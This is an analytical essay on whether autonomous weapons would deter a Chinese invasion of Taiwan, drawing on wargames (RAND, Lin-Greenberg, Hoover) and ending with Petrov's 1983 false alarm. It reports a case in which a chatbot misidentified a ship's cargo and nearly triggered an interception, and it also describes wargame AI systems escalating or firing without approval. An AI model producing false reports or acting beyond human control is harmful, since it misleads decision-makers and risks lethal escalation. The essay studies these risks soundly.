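Ukraine and Israel both used hidden drones in 2025 to surprise an enemy. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that enough autonomous weapons would make surprise attacks fail, so governments would stop attempting them. His example is Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend. His argument is fairly persuasive for a war that begins once the weapons are in place, but less so for the years before that, when China could see that they were being prepared.

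### Two versions of one invasion

In his April 2025 TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey asked his audience to imagine a Chinese surprise attack on Taiwan. Ballistic missiles destroy Taiwan's air bases and command centres before its forces fire a shot, and an invasion fleet sets out. The United States tries to help, but Chinese missiles sink its warships and Chinese forces shoot down its outnumbered pilots. The United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and Taiwan falls within weeks.

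Luckey blames a lack of numbers more than outdated technology. The American defence industry has spent decades making small quantities of very complicated weapons, while China, he says, has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. He gave no source for the eight days, but Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had similarly estimated in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023) that some long-range missiles would run out in less than a week. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also says that American operations in 2026 exposed how limited the country's stocks are.

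Luckey's second version begins with the same missiles, but this time autonomous drones that allies have already stationed in the region launch within seconds and intercept Chinese bombers and cruise missiles before they reach Taiwan. Uncrewed submarines, drone warships and AI-piloted fighters attack from unexpected directions, and no Chinese soldier gets ashore. Like Schmidt, Luckey thinks these machines need AI because there are too many for people to steer and an enemy could jam their radio links.

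Anduril sells weapons of this kind, including autonomous fighters and submarines, and China has sanctioned Luckey for arming Taiwan. In a Hoover Institution interview (2026), recorded in May, he told listeners "Don't trust me" and suggested they ask the officers who would have to use the weapons.

Luckey discusses deterrence only indirectly in that interview. He wants the United States to stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store", arming countries that are willing to defend themselves. He doubts that Americans would accept another D-Day, even for a just cause. He also wants a navy of a thousand ships or more, most with very small crews.

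In the TED talk, Luckey said that countries go to war only when they disagree about who will win, so a side that can plainly win won't have to fight. This resembles Fearon's argument about private information, but it leaves out Fearon's second explanation for war, in which a country attacks before its rival can grow stronger.

### Why a surprise attack would gain less

Luckey is describing deterrence by denial, in which China would hold back because it expected the invasion to fail. In his first scenario, China can win early because Taiwan's defence depends on a few air bases and headquarters. Suppose China has 1,000 missiles. If Taiwan keeps its aircraft at ten bases, China can fire 100 missiles at each. If Taiwan instead has 3,000 small launchers hidden around the island and China finds a fifth of them, even a perfect attack destroys 600 and leaves 2,400.

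Dispersal also gives the defender less reason to strike first. If the defender would lose 60 units by striking first and 100 by waiting and being struck, its break-even probability of an attack is 0.6. If dispersal reduces the loss from being struck to 65, the break-even probability rises to 0.92, so the defender can wait for much better evidence that an attack is coming.

Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) describe a similar defence in detail in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They disagree with Luckey about the first hours. They argue that China has so many missiles that trying to intercept them would be expensive and probably futile, so Taiwan's forces should hide, use decoys and fortifications, accept the damage, and save their weapons for the fleet.

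Their version is better for crisis stability because a force that can wait out a bombardment doesn't need to react to a warning. Drones that launch within seconds need either software to determine that a war has begun or commanders who will act on the first warning, so a false alarm could start the fighting.

The fleet would have to cross a strait 170 kilometres wide. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose attacking it from about 80 kilometres off Taiwan, with long-range drones, explosive boats, underwater drones and some cruise missiles. Within 40 kilometres of the island, mines would slow the landing craft while groups of 15 to 20 drones attacked them from several sides. The last five kilometres would take about ten minutes to cross, within sight of soldiers with short-range drones and rockets. The drones could disable a ship without sinking it by wrecking its radar or communications. By one estimate,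 China's navy can land only 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the more than 156,000 who landed in Normandy on the first day, so its ships would have to make repeated trips.

Cheap drones wouldn't do all of this alone. They would make Taiwan's expensive missiles more effective, but Taiwan would still need a lot of missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. China has more than 140 large warships. At ten ships per raid, damaging 140 would take 14 raids and 700 Harpoons, though later raids should do better as the ships used up their interceptors.

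Because China would jam communications, Pettyjohn and Campbell want the drones in the outer zone to attack any ship they meet. China then couldn't stop the drones by destroying a headquarters, but no person would approve each target. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that he would bet his life on software telling a destroyer from a fishing boat. He may be right about that, but it is harder to identify a civilian ship that China has requisitioned to carry supplies, or a militia boat fitted with reflectors to look like a warship on radar. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to use both.

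### Where the American plans stand

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, described a plan of this sort in June 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he wanted to turn the strait into "an unmanned hellscape" as soon as an invasion fleet set out, to make the attackers miserable for a month and give his other forces time to arrive. Some of the drones would come from Replicator, a programme that Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, according to the South China Morning Post.

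Press reports suggested that Replicator had delivered hundreds by then. Even so, it outlasted the administration that started it. Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, write that its basic approach and funding seem to have continued, and they quote Paparo as saying "It's alive" when asked about it in December 2025. The Pentagon has since started buying about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a forum that it was also developing larger attack drones with Paparo.

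The money for a much larger force is uncertain. The Trump administration asked for roughly $55 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in 2027, up from about $225 million (Fox News, *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*). Most of it depended on a special budget bill that Congress had not passed by mid-October (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, 2026). A Senate committee's regular defence bill included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that the special bill was probably dead, though he still hoped to find the money elsewhere (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

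Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan should build most of the force itself. American drones launched from outside Taiwan would have to fly further, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them. In July 2026, an American diplomat similarly urged Taiwan to build a "hornet's nest" of drones (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*). But Taiwan makes only an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, and its target for 2028 is 180,000.

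### Karp and Andreessen

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells AI and data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, makes a grander claim than Luckey. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska write that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that deterrence built on AI will replace it. They want a new Manhattan Project to give the United States and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced military AI. In a 2023 New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp had compared AI's builders with the physicists who made the atomic bomb, and argued that the United States should develop AI weapons because its adversaries wouldn't pause to debate them.

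It isn't obvious that AI weapons can deter war as nuclear weapons did. Any leader can picture a destroyed city, and a handful of surviving missiles is enough to threaten one. The quality of a rival's software is much harder to judge, and this year's lead may be gone next year. Exclusive control is also nearly the opposite of what Schelling recommended, which was that both sides have weapons that could survive an attack. Such control may not last, either, since the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Karp could answer that an autocracy with the same lead would be worse. That is a good reason to want to win the race, but it doesn't show that winning would prevent a war.

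Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anduril, makes a different claim in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He predicts that AI will sharply reduce death rates in war. Leaders make terrible decisions under pressure and with little information, he argues, and AI advisers would help them avoid mistakes and needless bloodshed. The language models that Jensen and colleagues tested don't yet look like such advisers, because they often gave different advice when asked the same question again. Luckey makes a related point about weapons, asking why anyone would prefer a mine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian armoured vehicle.

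Both may be right that AI could make a given war less deadly, but that wouldn't make war less likely. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a war that would kill 100,000 people, which is 5,000 expected deaths a year. If AI cuts the death toll to 40,000 but makes leaders so much more willing to go to war that the chance rises to 15 per cent, expected deaths rise to 6,000 a year. Luckey's argument is about the chance of war and Andreessen's is about how many people a war kills, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

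### The same weapons on the attack

China could use drones too. It could send swarms to hunt for Taiwan's launchers and exhaust its air defences before the fleet sailed, much as Russia has used cheap drones to wear down Ukraine's. China would also have more drones. Hicks and Sherman recall that one Chinese company, DJI, had nearly cornered the market in small commercial drones and many of their parts. Luckey himself says that money spent on developing a product goes about ten times as far in China. If the number of weapons decides the war, competing in mass production may favour China over the United States.

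Luckey's best answer is that geography helps the defender. China would have to send a fleet across open water to a small number of suitable beaches, land an army and keep it supplied. Taiwan only has to stop the invasion, and its forces can stay hidden until the fleet arrives. In Ukraine, drones have inflicted heavy losses on both armies when they try to advance, which suggests that drones help the side that can hold its position.

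That answer applies to an invasion, but China might try a blockade instead. Its ships could wait beyond the range of most of Taiwan's drones and turn back merchant vessels without firing at anyone. Taiwan or the United States might have to shoot first to break the blockade.

Luckey's interviewer at the Hoover Institution read him a warning by Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighters from opposing sides interact. Luckey replied that engineers can write software that responds the same way every time. This would help with a machine that behaves erratically, but Kissinger was worried about how opposing machines would interact. Even if each side's program were perfectly consistent, neither side would know how the other's would react, which is the problem Altmann and Sauer described.

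### The closing window

Suppose conquering Taiwan is worth 100 to China, the damage from a war is worth −40 to it whoever wins, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. If China has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, attacking is worth 20. If it expects an 80 per cent chance in five years, attacking then would be worth 40, so it should wait. Now suppose Taiwan and the United States announce a drone force that will cut China's chance to 30 per cent. Once the drones are in place, an attack is worth −10, so China won't attack. But an attack before they arrive is still worth 20, so China no longer gains by waiting.

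An attack made for that reason would be a preventive strike. Luckey ended his TED talk with the hope of preventing another Pearl Harbor, an attack that illustrates the danger. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent. Japan's naval planners knew that the new ships would make the US fleet far stronger than their own within a few years. That prospect and the American oil embargo of 1941 helped persuade Japan's leaders to fight while they thought they still had a chance.

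China would have years of warning before the navy Luckey wants was ready. He told the Hoover Institution that making a useful difference would take about five years, and doing "the really interesting things" about ten. Replicator's managers publicised its purpose and timetable because they thought this would help deter China. They kept the details secret, so Chinese planners learned when the drones were supposed to arrive but not how well they would work.

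However, the danger exists only if China already expects to gain from a war. If it puts its chance of winning today at 35 per cent, an attack is worth −5, and learning that its chances will get worse gives it no reason to attack now. That might change if peace were also becoming less attractive, for example because Taiwan seemed about to declare independence.

Recent evidence suggests that China isn't in a hurry to invade. Paparo's April 2026 report to Congress still names 2027 as the year by which China wants its forces to be ready, but an American intelligence assessment earlier that year backed away from projections that it might invade by then, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon’s Asia commander seeks funds to deter China on Taiwan* (2026). Easton's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026) finds that many Chinese military experts take the drone plans seriously and some also see them as a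 ploy to weaken China's resolve. The experts recommend responses including laser weapons on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. Easton doesn't list an early invasion among these responses, though China would be unlikely to publicize such a plan.

Leaving Taiwan weakly defended is dangerous too. Pettyjohn and Campbell think an invasion becomes more likely as the military balance shifts towards China. In the example, if nobody opposes China, it waits five years and then attacks with better odds. Building the drones may make the danger come sooner, but it also creates a chance of avoiding it.

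### War without soldiers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, raised a different objection in interviews in 2025. He argued that powerful countries hesitate to invade weaker ones partly because their own soldiers would be killed, and that they would face much less opposition at home if they lost only robots.

Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman, Shayne Longpre and Kanaka Rajan develop this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability* (2024). When machines replace soldiers, they write, leaders risk less politically by starting a war. That makes it easier to get away with attacking a weak enemy. It also makes small clashes between equally strong countries more likely, and some of those could escalate. The argument doesn't require the weapons to be superhuman, to malfunction or to kill civilians.

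Luckey's own remarks support part of this. He says Americans no longer want long foreign wars, and that his software could deploy "millions of weapons without risking millions of lives". If the fear of casualties has kept the United States out of some wars, removing that fear should make those wars easier to start. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days with no allied deaths in combat, and NATO's leaders had ruled out a ground invasion from the beginning. They might not have fought if they had expected thousands of their soldiers to die.

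But a country that can fight without losing many soldiers can also make a more believable promise to defend an ally. If China thinks American voters wouldn't tolerate thousands of dead sailors, it may doubt that the United States would defend Taiwan. It would have less reason to doubt this if the United States could send machines instead. In some wargames, players have also retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew, which might keep small clashes from escalating.

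Hinton's argument applies better to bombing a country than to conquering one. China can't hold Taiwan with drones alone, so it would have to send tens of thousands of soldiers across the strait, and Taiwan would aim its drones at them. A weaker country with enough cheap weapons could therefore inflict the casualties that Hinton expects an invader to avoid by using robots. A country without such weapons, facing an enemy that only wants to punish it from the air, would not have this protection.

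### What the argument requires

Luckey's case depends heavily on how armed forces store the weapons. He told the Hoover Institution that he would like to build a thousand mostly autonomous ships, seal them in giant wrappers filled with argon gas, and leave them until a war begins. This would save a lot of money on crews and maintenance. But rows of wrapped ships in dry dock would be as tempting a target as the air bases in his first scenario because, like the drones in sheds in Schmidt's case, they would be packed together. Pettyjohn and Campbell's launchers would be safer, because a pickup truck with drones in the back looks like any other pickup truck. Taiwan would also need most of its stock on the island before a war. If it depended on American convoys for more, China would have a reason to attack the convoys first.

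The weapons' range also affects the incentive to strike first. A drone that can fly 50 kilometres threatens an invasion fleet and little else. Pettyjohn and Campbell want some drones to have a range of at least 300 kilometres, so that the drones can take indirect routes and wait for targets. From Taiwan's west coast, those could also reach ports on the Chinese mainland. In a crisis, Taiwan might then be tempted to attack the fleet before it sailed, and China might be tempted to destroy the drones before Taiwan could use them.

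The greatest danger would come from weapons that could reach China's nuclear forces. A navy could use large autonomous submarines, like those Anduril builds for Australia, to search for Chinese missile submarines. On land, China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so drones sent to destroy the launchers that threaten Taiwan or American bases might also destroy part of China's nuclear force by accident. China's leaders might not believe it was a mistake. Luckey's argument is much stronger if the weapons can stop an invasion without threatening China's ability to retaliate.

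His talk also skips the years between a Taiwan that can't defend itself and one that can. Taiwan could make those years less dangerous by starting with small drones, mines and decoys, which it can build and hide gradually, so that China never sees a date after which an invasion would be hopeless. A thousand-ship navy would take about a decade to build, and China could watch its progress by satellite. Taiwan now makes about a twentieth as many small drones as it hopes to make in 2028, and Congress has yet to approve most of the American money. China therefore has little reason to think it must act soon, but also little reason to expect an invasion to meet the defence Luckey described.

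## Wargames on fast and uncrewed forces

Luckey's proposed defence of Taiwan depends on uncrewed weapons, some of which would have to launch within seconds of a Chinese attack. Two wargames suggest very different courses for a crisis between such forces. In the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which a confrontation in East Asia grew from a cyberattack into a missile battle. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that military players who lost a drone were much less willing to hit back than those who lost a crewed aircraft. Both results can be right, because leaders may care less about losing machines and still have too little time to stop them from fighting.

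### Why speed matters

An automated weapon can detect a threat and fire in far less time than a person needs to understand a report. Suppose two fleets are close together, and each side's software responds to the other's last move within five seconds. If it takes five minutes to brief a commander and get a decision, the two programs could make 60 moves before the decision arrives. By then a battle may have already started, leaving the commander to decide only how to fight it.

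Weapons still take time to arrive. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second takes more than five minutes to travel 100 kilometres, so a commander might be able to hold back a second salvo before the first lands. But software can respond to a launch without waiting for impact, and a cyberattack has almost no travel time.

In a 2019 paper, *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz imagined the Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous weapons. As Joshua Keating recounts in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), President Kennedy could have programmed his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to run the American blockade. That might have made the blockade more credible, much as a driver in a game of chicken can win if the other driver sees him throw his steering wheel out of the window. But Soviet captains couldn't have seen a setting in American software, and Kennedy could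 have changed it without telling them.

Kennedy would also have lost some useful freedom to make exceptions. On the second day of the real blockade, the US Navy hailed the Soviet tanker Bucharest and let it through, partly because he wanted to give Soviet leaders more time. A program could have made the same exception only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Horowitz expected armed forces to be wary of such systems for that reason.

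Horowitz said at an event described in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed could help a country win faster but also lose faster. A government that expects a losing war to last months can negotiate or ask allies for help before it considers nuclear weapons. If it might lose within hours, it has to decide more in advance, which makes launch on warning and pre-delegation more attractive. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment gave Keating the example of a war over Taiwan that the United States wins quickly because it is much better at using AI. China's leaders would then be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away, even if the United States had never aimed at a Chinese nuclear missile.

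In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects leaders in a fast-moving war to rely more on intuition. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning.

An AI system can leave the enemy's leaders with less time too. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Middlebury Institute, described a case to Keating in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a long-range conventional missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but Chinese leaders might now have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the attack is nuclear.

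### The flash-crash comparison

In his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, fears a "flash war", in which opposing military systems react to each other as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of May 2010.

American regulators traced the crash partly to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a mutual fund. The program set its pace by the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. By this account, the damage came from the way the programs interacted, and it could happen even if each one followed instructions its owner thought sensible.

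The crash ended in a way that a battle probably couldn't. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices. No similar authority controls two hostile fleets, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. A navy could build a pause into its own software, but a warship that pauses alone may be hit, whereas a trading firm that pauses loses some business.

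Battles also lack the tendency of markets to correct themselves. Very cheap shares usually attract buyers, whereas a navy that loses ships has more reason to attack.

The comparison with the market crash may be too gloomy in one respect. After the crash, investors saw that nothing important had happened to the companies whose shares had fallen. Two governments could similarly decide that a clash between their machines had been an accident and refuse to continue it. Whether they would depends on how people react to such a clash, and wargames offer some evidence about that.

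### RAND's game in East Asia

RAND set its game in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan and South Korea had deployed AI and autonomous systems in large numbers. People made most of the decisions for the United States and Japan, and most of the forces those two countries put at risk were uncrewed. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had people aboard many of its vessels.

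The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the moves in December 2020. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack did little harm because the carrier was not very modern and didn't depend much on Laoshi. China only watched as the United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous mode.

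China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see its purpose, and the blockade failed. China then escalated, using submarines, AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game.

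China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. Some missiles got through the defences, and the damage and casualties persuaded the United States and Japan to withdraw beyond the missiles' range. China declared victory and the game ended, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, however, misunderstanding seems to have done at least as much harm as speed. The one-ship blockade would have puzzled the Americans no matter how long they had to think about it. China may also have treated uncrewed ships and aircraft as fairly safe targets because destroying them killed nobody, but the United States and Japan eventually decided not to tolerate further losses. RAND expects machines to be worse than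 people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

RAND also drew the more general lesson that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces on the battlefield are machines, because people can stop to think and losing machines hurts less than losing people. Escalation is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. China's side resembled the more dangerous arrangement, and the American and Japanese side resembled the safer one.

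But the safer arrangement had a military drawback. The United States and Japan mostly reacted to China, which chose when to escalate and claimed victory at the end. A government that studied this game might give its own machines more authority. Schmidt called this pressure the "asymmetry of restraint".

Some players changed how much freedom their autonomous systems had in order to show resolve, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. RAND thought that crewed forces might still deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. During the Cold War, the small American garrison in West Berlin couldn't have held off the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed Americans and made it hard for the United States to stay out. A drone ship can't serve that purpose. This is a problem for Luckey, who wants large numbers of them, although RAND also found that replacing crewed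 systems with uncrewed ones need not make an ally seem less committed. In another wargame, Aquatic Tiger, the Atlantic Council judged that long-range underwater drones would help defend Taiwan but wouldn't be decisive, partly because the strait is shallow and narrow.

A single game shows that capable people, given these forces and this scenario, can end up in a missile battle, but not how often they would. RAND's game could have turned out as it did whether crises like this led to a missile battle one time in 20 or 19 times in 20. Critics writing in War on the Rocks complain that small numbers of games and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming but would be unacceptable in other sciences. Another article there argues that when researchers play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players make their decisions. RAND's most useful result may therefore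 be the confusion over the blockade, because it shows a specific way an AI's plan could mislead an opponent.

### Lin-Greenberg's shot-down aircraft

Real incidents had already suggested that governments tolerate the loss of a drone. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million. Donald Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes. But these incidents also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the missing crew mattered.

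Lin-Greenberg gave seven teams the same crisis, changing only the aircraft. The teams were made up of 28 people with military experience, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, the United States is supporting an invented ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died.

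| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One player suggested sending Katunia a bill, and the player's team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But the teams still wanted the United States to respond, and proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and displays of air power.

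Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily and were willing to take greater risks, including sending troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. They still tried to limit the fighting. After a long argument, one team settled on striking a single missile site from friendly airspace, because some members thought a larger attack would go too far and others thought doing nothing would invite more attacks on Americans.

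Seven games are too few to estimate how often real officers would retaliate, but the split between the teams is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three teams that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

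The players were all American, and they were responding to the loss of one old, unarmed drone to a fictional enemy weaker than China or Russia. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could provoke a harsher response, especially from a country with few drones. That is roughly what happened in RAND's game, where the United States and Japan tolerated the loss of several uncrewed systems before they sank a submarine.

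### Putting speed and restraint together

Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk, and no software fired back while they talked. His experiment therefore tests how leaders feel about losing a machine, but it does not test the argument about speed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose leaders choose to retaliate after half of attacks on crewed forces, but after only a tenth of attacks on uncrewed ones. Suppose also that automated forces, where a country uses them, have a 30 per cent chance of widening a clash before anyone can stop them. An incident escalates if leaders retaliate or if automated forces widen the clash.

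| Forces and control | Chance that one incident escalates | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed, people decide | 50% | 97% |
| Uncrewed, people decide | 10% | 41% |
| Uncrewed, automatic response | 37% | 90% |
| Crewed, automatic response | 65% | 99% |

The best and worst arrangements in the first column match RAND's conclusion. Removing the crew makes an incident much safer, but letting machines respond automatically takes away most of that benefit.

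The second column matters because drones may also make incidents more common. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it has no crew. Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to grow. On the invented numbers, a country that replaced one crewed incident with five uncrewed ones would reduce its risk only from 50 to 41 per cent, even with people making every decision. With automatic responses, the risk would rise to 90 per cent.

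The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 partly supports both sides of the argument. Keating calls it probably the first armed conflict in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-augmented weapons. Both countries sent drones across the border, which let them attack without risking pilots. They still went on to strike each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire on the fourth day. But the escalation took days, so leaders had time to stop it. False reports on social media, some of them made with AI, may have pushed both countries towards aggression more than fast weapons did.

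### The Hoover Institution's Taiwan game

In autumn 2025 Keating joined a wargame at the Hoover Institution, where Jacquelyn Schneider has studied AI and escalation for several years. A bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists met in Washington and played senior Chinese military leaders advising Xi Jinping. In the scenario, set in May 2026, the United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, both countries have sent forces to the area, and a Chinese militia boat has fired on an American helicopter.

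In the game, a Chinese commander asked for permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. The hub could save ships that would otherwise be lost while their crews waited for orders. But it had never been used in combat, and its 95 per cent accuracy in tests would mean about ten mistakes among the 200 ships and aircraft nearby. Keating's team turned it on but required a human to approve each shot. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some people aboard. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to declaring an alliance.

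Because the malfunction appears to have been part of the script, the game can't show how likely such a failure is. It is better evidence of what the players wanted. Every group kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis got worse. This counts against the idea that pressure quickly drives leaders to hand control to machines, though the players were in a conference room and faced no real attack. Lamparth and colleagues used a more controlled design in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), where human teams also set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. They randomly varied what each team learned about the weapon, which makes it possible to compare how teams with different information used it.

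Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee caution. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes another Taiwan game in which human players threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted merchant ships through the strait, while an AI recommended more defensive moves.

The person in the loop may also get most of their information from the machine. Keating raised this on a Lawfare podcast, asking what human control means if the human gets all their information from AI. In the Hoover game, an officer asked to approve a shot would probably have seen a target that the hub itself had labelled hostile. With seconds to decide and no other source to check, the officer could easily approve a shot at the wrong target.

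## A false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, and the 1983 missile alarm

In spring 2026, American forces seem to have faced a version of the problem in the Hoover Institution game when people in charge relied on information from software. They prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, also rightly doubted a satellite warning of five American missiles in flight. Whether people would catch such errors in a worse crisis depends largely on how likely they already think an attack is.

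### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The author was an analyst at Special Operations Command who had information about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Ynetnews, which retold CNN's story at length, says the analyst entered this information into a chatbot. The software combined public sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst used AI again to help write up this answer in the military's usual intelligence format, then circulated it.

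Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence report. Officers normally take that format to mean that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it probably made the first step's weakness harder to see.

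### What nobody has confirmed

CNN's account relies entirely on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship. Only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-assisted report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

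CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference between the two may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial products. The ship's name and the date are not public, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*. No one has explained what made officials look again. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, no one has said which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

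The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a separate request, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The wide coverage does little to confirm the incident if every article retells CNN's report.

Four days after CNN's story, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about his use of chatbots. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they asked for a closed briefing by 11 November. These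 requests show that the politicians took the story seriously, but they are not independent evidence that it is true.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs that the Americans were planning a surprise attack.

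The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, since a serious first strike would use hundreds to destroy as much of the Soviet force as possible. He also distrusted the system because it was new.

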